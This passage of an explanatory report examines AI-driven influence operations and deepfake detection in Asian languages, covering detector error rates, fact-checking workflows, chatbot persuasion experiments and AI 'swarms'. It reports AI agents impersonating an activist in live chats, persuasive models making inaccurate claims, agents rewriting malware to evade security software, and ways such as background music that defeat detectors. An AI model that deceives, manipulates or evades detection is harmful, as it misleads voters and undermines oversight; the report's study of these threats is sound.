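Outsiders cannot easily check whether staffing has improved. Bhatia and Elswah don't report how many Tamil reviewers any platform has or how much they are paid. The European Union requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each of its official languages, but that rule doesn't cover Tamil, Tagalog or Assamese.

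Companies have also been secretive about their software. After the Easter Sunday bombings in Sri Lanka in 2019, critics said one large American company had no hate speech classifiers in Tamil or Sinhala. A former employee told Bhatia and Elswah that the company eventually used one but kept quiet about it. The employee could not tell whether the company had lacked the tools or had chosen not to use them.

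### Meta's answer

Meta says newer AI largely solves the problem of language coverage. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, the new systems handle languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the old ones covered about 80 languages. Meta promises to switch to the new systems only where they have outperformed the existing ones in all its tests. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that the company is also reducing its use of outside moderation firms such as Accenture. Meta said in a newsroom post, quoted by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, that people would still review some content.

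The independent tests make part of this claim believable. GPT-4o lost far less performance than the older kind of moderation service when the language changed, and Meta's new tools also use large language models. A single large model also avoids the need to choose one classifier for a sentence that mixes two languages.

But a system can cover a language and still handle it inaccurately. The small Llama model in Ng and colleagues' tests could produce an answer for every Tagalog sentence, but many of the answers were wrong. The 98% is also a share of people, not posts, so someone in Davao who speaks Cebuano, Tagalog and English could count as covered even if the system handled Cebuano badly. And beating the existing system is easy in a language where that system was poor.

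Meta has faced years of criticism over hate speech in Myanmar. *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*, by the campaign group Human Rights Myanmar, found that Facebook's systems deleted half of the hate speech that called for action. That result may not apply to Tagalog or Hindi, and it doesn't cover the harmless posts Facebook removed.

The staff cuts could also weaken the new systems, which need people to label examples in each language, notice when "kadrun" or "plastic" takes on a new meaning, and review appeals from users who were only quoting an insult. Meta could show that its systems work well by publishing, for each language, how much hate speech they miss and how many of their removals it later reverses.

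## Can detection tools recognise fakes in these languages?

To find a deepfake, a platform or fact-checker has to work out how someone made the recording, which is a different task from judging what a post means, as moderation software tries to do. The best detectors trained on Indian and Southeast Asian speech have error rates of about 3% or less in laboratory tests. But when researchers tried 11 detectors on clips from social media in 2026, all of them did little or no better than guessing. Hindi clips were only slightly harder than English ones.

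### What each method can establish

A forensic classifier looks for traces that a generator leaves in a file, such as odd frequencies in a voice or lips slightly out of time. People often can't hear or see these traces. Like a text classifier, it learns from labelled examples and gives each new clip a score. A high score means the clip resembles the fakes in the training data, so the classifier may miss fakes from a new generator. The score also doesn't show whether a clip misleads anyone. It should be high for a translated speech that Modi approved and low for a shallowfake cut from genuine footage.

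Many video classifiers examine only faces, because deepfakes used to show one person talking to the camera. Shaastra's *Believe it or not* explains that developers had to rethink this approach when generators began to create whole scenes. The AI-generated video of Philippine students defending Sara Duterte did not use a face swap, so a classifier would have had to search the entire picture for traces of AI generation.

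Provenance metadata, such as Content Credentials, accompanies a file. A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive some copying that would remove metadata. Either can be strong evidence of where a clip came from, and both work as well in Cebuano as in English. A clip with neither could be real or fake, because most genuine recordings carry no such mark and forgers can easily avoid one.

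Human investigators look for the original of a suspected fake. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of suspected fakes from 2024, analysts searched the web for matching images and quotations, then compared the clips with full-length recordings from trusted sources. This method also catches shallowfakes. In January 2026, a video seemed to show Surinder Choudhary, the deputy chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, calling Modi an agent of Pakistan's intelligence service. CyberPeace's *Digitally Manipulated Video Misrepresents Surinder Choudhary’s Remarks on PM Modi* (2026) reports that the footage came from a genuine media appearance. After tracing the footage, CyberPeace's staff ran the audio through a detection tool, which indicated that the voice was partly AI-generated.

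A supposedly private recording, like the one of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan, has no public original. The *Deepfake-Eval-2024* analysts could not tell some AI voices from skilled human impersonators. When they could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it sounded wrong to them and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

### Why comments are different

These methods are of little use against a ten-word comment. Pasting text into Facebook leaves no metadata, and there is no original recording to find. A classifier would have only the words to analyse, and a person could easily have written the same ones. Many people also use chatbots to translate or tidy up opinions they sincerely hold, so proof that AI wrote a comment would not show that anyone was paid to post it.

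Investigators therefore look at how accounts behave. PressOne.PH, for example, found 25 accounts posting the same screenshot at almost the same time. This kind of evidence doesn't depend on the language, but it shows coordination rather than the use of AI.

### When the language or the generator changes

Most tests of speech detectors report an equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector's threshold is set so that it misclassifies the same share of fakes and genuine clips. A detector with a rate of 5% misses 5% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips, while one with a rate of 50% does no better than chance.

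*IndicSynth* (Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta, 2025) contains about 4,000 hours of fake speech in 12 Indian languages. *SEA-Spoof* (2025) contains fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Indonesian, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, made with 14 speech generators. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) covers the same six languages, and *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (Girish, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 Indian languages. The table shows the equal error rates of existing detectors in these tests.

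| Test | Detector | Standard test, mostly English | Local languages | Local languages, after training on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | AASIST | 0.8% | 33% to 93% | Not tested |
| *SEA-Spoof* | MoLEx | 1.3% | 43.8% | 0.2% |
| Phukan and colleagues | AASIST | 6.8% | 28.1% | 15.7% |
| Girish and colleagues | AASIST | 10.1% | 40.3% | 12.5% |

The detectors did much worse on the local languages, but other things had changed besides the language. In Sharma and colleagues' Hindi tests, AASIST had an error rate of 42% on fakes from a program that reads text aloud in a cloned voice, and 82% on fakes from one that converts one speaker's recording into another's voice. An error rate above 50% means the detector tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real speech. It may have treated background noise in the real recordings as a sign of forgery.

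The generator also mattered in *SEA-Spoof*. Before local training, MoLEx had an error rate of 36% on fakes from freely available generators and 61% on those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. Training cut the error rate to 0.2%, but the same 14 generators produced both the training and the test fakes, so the result may not hold for other generators. The training also raised MoLEx's error rate on the standard test from 1.3% to 5.6%. Another detector, AASIST3, had an error rate of about 34% on both the standard test and the Southeast Asian one, so the change of language made no difference for that detector.

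Phukan et al. and Girish et al. also tested their detectors on fakes made with methods not used in training. Phukan et al.'s own detector had an error rate of 2.8% on familiar methods and 3.2% on new ones. The error rate of Girish et al.'s detector, SATYAM, rose from 3.3% to 5.2%, and to 7.4% when the recordings were noisy.

These results are encouraging, but both teams made their fakes by running genuine recordings through neural codecs, AI programs that compress and rebuild sound, without changing the speaker or the words. A detector could do well by recognising traces of the codec, which also appear in genuine recordings compressed this way. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that neural codecs are now common in everyday communication. It found that such compression sharply worsened detectors' performance, most of all for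 those that had learned to treat codec traces as a sign of forgery.

Girish and colleagues' results also suggest that a detector doesn't always need training in the local language. After training on English fakes alone, SATYAM had an error rate of 7.4% on Indian languages, while AASIST's was 40.3%. SATYAM uses part of Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 96 languages, which may explain some of the difference. SATYAM also did fairly well when trained on one Indian language family and tested on another, with error rates of about 8%.

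General audio models could not replace a trained detector. Girish and colleagues tested whether Qwen2-Audio, a freely available model, could tell real recordings from fake ones, and its best version was right only 13% of the time. Their method produced about ten fakes from each genuine recording, so a model that labelled everything real would have scored roughly 9%.

SATYAM's results give some hope for languages that these four studies left out, including Assamese, Javanese and every Philippine language. The studies also did not test speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, as the fake Marcos did when he told soldiers to retaliate against China. *Tell me Habibi, is it Real or Fake?* (2025) introduced a set of deepfakes that mix Arabic and English and found them unusually hard for both software and people to detect. Accents may matter too. *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) collected genuine and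 fake English speech from 50 Indian speakers because the main existing collections contained so little Indian-accented English.

*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (November 2026) reports that a new detector caught all but 17 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. But the test contained no genuine speech, as the paper acknowledges, so a program that labelled every recording fake would have scored higher.

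Language also affects video detectors. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) trained four detectors on English talking-head videos, and their performance fell by 3% to 19% on Chinese videos and by 10% to 13% on Spanish videos. Different speech requires different lip movements. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026), in *BabelFake*, tested fakes in five European languages and found that difficulty depended on which picture and voice tools the forger combined. Detectors did much worse when a fake kept the genuine voice.

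### When the clip comes from social media

A clip on Facebook or TikTok has usually been compressed and often edited, and either can hide a generator's traces. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on genuine and fake clips of 180 public figures, collected from seven platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. The clips covered 14 languages, but Hindi was the only one from India and none was from Southeast Asia. All 11 detectors had error rates between 40% and 50%, although most had error rates below 2% on a standard English test.

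Li and colleagues broke down the results by language for three of the detectors. The detectors' error rates were 34%, 45% and 46% in English and 37%, 43% and 47% in Hindi. The Hindi sample was small, but the detectors did about as well in Hindi as in English. Better training data made a larger difference. A detector trained on SpoofCeleb, an existing collection of fake speech, had an error rate of 28%, compared with 49% for one of the same design trained on the standard English data.

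Background music is a particular problem for audio detectors. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* examined the mistakes that detectors still made after extra training on part of its collection. Accuracy was 7% lower for speech in languages other than English, but 18% lower for clips with background music, mainly because the detectors missed more fakes. Songs are easy to add and common in campaign videos, so a forger could defeat a detector without trying to.

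Developers can prepare for this. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose organisers compressed recordings, added music and sound effects, and cut out brief moments to imitate a poor connection. The final round had more than 100,000 recordings, some of them in Vietnamese and Singapore English. The organisers' own detector, which they had not adapted to such damage, had an error rate of 38% in an English practice round and 43% in the final. Most of the error was therefore already present in English. The winning team achieved an error rate of 5.1%. Luong and colleagues caution that real apps may alter sound in ways their simulation did not reproduce.

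Other obstacles have little to do with language:

- **Short clips.** Rakesh Dubbudu, who founded the Indian fact-checking organisation Factly, said in an article carried by Magzter that detectors can't give conclusive results on videos shorter than ten seconds.
- **Genuine pictures with a false voice.** The Choudhary video was of this kind. *MADBench* (2026) introduced what it describes as the first test of fake speech and fake background sound laid separately over real video.
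- **Captions.** Image detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* were 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them, which is how many political memes look.

Commercial tools have done better than free ones, but by less than their price might suggest. In December 2024, the best commercial tools correctly classified 89% of the audio in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, 82% of the images and 78% of the videos. The audio figure is probably too high, because the analysts had used commercial detectors to label some of the recordings. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) later raised a free image detector's accuracy from 63% to 81%, largely by choosing better training settings. The newest commercial tools may be stronger, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (July 2026) still described a gap between laboratory results and performance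 on fakes in circulation, and cited audits of commercial tools on political deepfakes as further evidence of it.

### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit combines software with human judgement. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and media organisations, set it up in March 2024, weeks before the general election. Its head, Pamposh Raina (2024), in *Year of elections*, described how it worked:

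1. Someone sends a suspicious recording or video to the unit on WhatsApp, where a bot guides them through the process.
2. Staff review the file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools.
3. If at least three tools indicate AI, the unit asks outside forensic experts to examine the file.
4. The unit publishes a report on its website and sends it to the person who submitted the file.

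The reports include fact-checks from partner newsrooms because the unit decides only whether media is synthetic. The partners also translate clips and explain regional rumours, which a detector can't do. After the unit alerted ElevenLabs, the company banned several users who had made misleading voices with its software.

Raina's account dates from August 2024 and gives no turnaround times. The delay of about three days over the false order to the Philippine armed forces suggests that speed matters. File quality matters too, as with the blurry first copy of the Marcos drug video. Journalists elsewhere can also get expert help through the Deepfake Rapid Response Force, described in WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*.

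Requiring three tools to agree prevents many false alarms, but it may also keep some fakes from reaching the experts. Raina said that tools struggled with AI speech mixed with music or noise. If only two tools recognise such a clip as fake, the rule does not call for referring it to the experts.

### How often would a flag be right?

When fakes are rare, even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms, as with rare hate speech. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 1% are fake. Its tool performs about as well as the RADAR winner, catching 95% of the fakes and wrongly flagging 5% of the genuine clips. It would then flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine clips.

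| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged clips, about 16%, are fake. If the platform automatically labelled every flagged clip as AI, about five in six labels would be wrong. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then cite the label as proof that the recording was fake. The tool would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of genuine clips for even half of the labels to be right.

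The same tool would be far more useful to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, because people send it clips they suspect. If half of those clips were fake, 95% of the flags would be correct.

A platform could also reduce false alarms by flagging a clip only when several tools agree. If three such tools made their mistakes independently, all three would catch about 86 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag only one or two of the 9,900 genuine clips. But real tools' mistakes aren't independent, because developers often train the tools on the same datasets, and a song or heavy compression can mislead all three at once.

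Under India's new rules, platforms are expected to use detection tools, which could help them choose which clips people should examine. In this example, reviewers would examine 590 clips instead of 10,000, including 95 of the 100 fakes. They would still need a way to tell the 95 fakes from the 495 genuine clips, which is hardest for a voice recording with no public original.

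## What could future influence operations do that these did not?

Better AI would correct some of the faults that exposed these operations, but it would not by itself attract readers. Operation High Five already had usable Taglish comments in early 2025, and almost nobody replied to them. The table separates what a better model can fix from what still depends on the operator's money, patience and audience.

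| Weakness | Example | What better AI changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | One caption on 25 X accounts | Rewords each post | Accounts that post at the same moment |
| Repeated videos | High Five's five TikTok channels | Makes new versions cheaply | Viewers have to want to watch |
| Visible mistakes | Six judges in a court that has three | Removes most of them | The person shown can still deny it |
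| Empty profiles | High Five's Facebook commenters | Invents a life story and daily posts | Real friends, and the platform's checks |
| Little engagement | Most networks described so far | Very little | Followers, influencers or paid advertising |

### What chatbots achieve in a long conversation

Future influence operations could use AI to argue back and forth with one person at a time, which experiments suggest makes it more persuasive. The covert networks in these three countries mostly posted short comments and didn't continue the conversation. Indonesian candidates did run chatbots in 2024, but those were built to answer questions about policy.

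In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the UK each chat with one of 19 language models. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the models moved opinion 9.4 points towards the side they argued for. A chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

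The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with checkable claims. About 19% of the claims were mostly inaccurate, rising to 30% in the most persuasive set-ups. Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point on average. Extra training made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so an operator would not need a leading company's chatbot.

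In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how conversations with AI chatbots affected support for candidates. Brief chats moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* reports that the participants lived in the United States, Canada and Poland. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may differ in a real campaign.

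Newer models have become more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants, all fluent in English, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AI moved opinion on British policy questions by about 14 points, compared with about eight for elite debaters, four of them world champions, and about seven for professional canvassers. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

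None of these experiments took place in the Philippines, Indonesia or India, or tested messages in Tagalog, Indonesian or Hindi. The points measure agreement with a policy, not votes. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still opposes the policy, and may choose a candidate for other reasons.

### From a paid chat to a comment section

Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour and typically stayed for 14 minutes. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. A High Five comment had room for one claim at most, and a voter could scroll past without reading it.

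In those experiments, the AI also had the advantage of writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An account posing as an ordinary Filipino would face much the same limit, since nobody types hundreds of words in a second. Even with that limit, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and an agency could run many copies at once.

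The persuaders in these experiments were all strangers to the people they talked to. The results may not carry over to family WhatsApp groups, or to committed partisans like those in the Indonesian survey. AI labels may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive.

### Groups of AI-run accounts

The most widely discussed warning of 2026 concerns "swarms", groups of AI-run accounts that work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument and was published in *Science* in January 2026. One co-author is Maria Ressa, a founder of the Philippine news site Rappler. According to a summary of the paper, a swarm could coordinate in real time, enter existing communities, pass as human, test messages and keep the versions that work,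 and stay active for a long time. The main danger is what UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) calls "synthetic consensus", a false impression that everyone agrees.

High Five also tried to create that impression, but it relied on people to give the instructions and used fixed batches of comments. A swarm could respond to what readers wrote and still draw on it the following week.

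Some of these capabilities already exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes nine influence operations that used the company's Claude models. In the one most like a swarm, people whom Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group shared an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent kept long-term memory files, so it could keep producing material without someone directing each session. Its operators had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise AI was involved.

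In a second case, an Istanbul technology company built a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, a neighbor of Indonesia and the Philippines, with about a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site. The platform used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 constituencies on race, religion and royalty. The operators' dashboard showed millions of views for one senior official's account, a figure Anthropic could not verify.

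In Bangladesh, one man wrote a program that requested false Bengali news in batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, and another program that queued the finished videos for YouTube. The videos promoted the Awami League, the party ousted in 2024, to rural supporters who read little. Anthropic found no evidence that the party paid for the operation.

None of the three operations was a full swarm. People chose the message in each case, and a committee approved the Iranian group's material. Anthropic put the Iranian and Malaysian operations in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, and the Bangladeshi one in Category 3 because matching videos had appeared on several channels. The technology probably isn't holding such groups back. In cyberattacks described in the same Anthropic report, teams of agents worked for hours or days with minimal supervision, and a Russian espionage group's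 agents rewrote its malware whenever security software detected it.

The main objection is that even a thousand automated accounts still need an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, and that platforms can demand proof of identity. Schroeder and colleagues themselves write that the swarms' ultimate impact "is not predetermined". People may also stop trusting strangers online. Kevin Leyton-Brown, one of the co-authors, expects this to favour celebrities over grassroots messages, according to UBC Computer Science's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026). In the Philippines, that would help vloggers and politicians who already have millions of followers.

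The objection is weaker for small communities, such as the Philippine student group whose page a few dozen accounts could dominate. A town's Facebook group or a mayoral race could be just as easy to overwhelm, and journalists are less likely to notice.

### What operators were doing in 2026

OpenAI's reports from this year support the view that an audience matters more than good text. The clearest evidence in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), comes from a network linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda brand. A user in the network generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. This was not a controlled experiment because the tweets were worded differently,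 but wording is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The same report describes a much bigger organisation with no better results. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user's status reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local computers. But the campaign's YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days, by the user's count.

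Some operators are now trying to make their fake accounts more convincing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes an operator that was probably a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. Its staff planned long-lasting Facebook personas with everyday lives, but most of the posts OpenAI found still drew little or no engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian group that invented a think tank, which ranked countries by "sovereignty" and used the names of famous scholars. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The group used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the think tank's site.

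Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that some other operators had switched to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans hindered them (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

 

### Three paths to 2028 and 2029

Local consultancies are the most likely to expand, because they already have clients and AI cuts their costs. In Kenya, Anthropic found a marketer who generated political tweets in batches of 50 and used the same template to advertise shops. OpenAI had passed on a tip about a returning offender on its own service. The tweets stayed on one platform and apparently reached no real audience, but candidates for mayor as well as president could afford a service this cheap. Before the 2028 Philippine election, the sign to watch for is long exchanges between suspected accounts and unconnected users. Researchers can use High Five's very low reply counts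 as a baseline. The same test would work in Indonesia and India before their 2029 elections.

Openly partisan AI video has the best chance of reaching voters, since parties already have followers and do not need fake accounts. The legal and reputational risks that Daepp and colleagues described did little to restrain the BJP in Assam. Better tools will mostly help people produce content faster and in more languages. Four months before each national vote, researchers could repeat Bellingcat's one-month count of party posts to see whether the share of unlabelled AI attacks has grown. In Indonesia, where the best-known official AI content of 2024 flattered candidates or promoted a party, even a few attack videos on a major party's own account would be a change.

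Foreign operators gain the most from AI's language skills but start with the smallest local audience. Anthropic describes a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic and used Claude to approach potential recruits in Syrian dialect over several days. Scammers probably based in Cambodia found Indonesian men through paid advertisements, then used an AI chatbot and human staff to draw them in. Political operators could also combine AI's language skills with paid advertising, although some platforms apply extra checks to political ads.

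They could also reach readers through established news outlets. A probably Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in February had little success on Facebook, but African news sites published its articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from Bergen. OpenAI searched Norwegian research records and found no record of him. Before the 2028 and 2029 elections, a sign of a similar operation would be commentary in Philippine, Indonesian or Indian regional outlets by experts whose claimed universities have no record of them.
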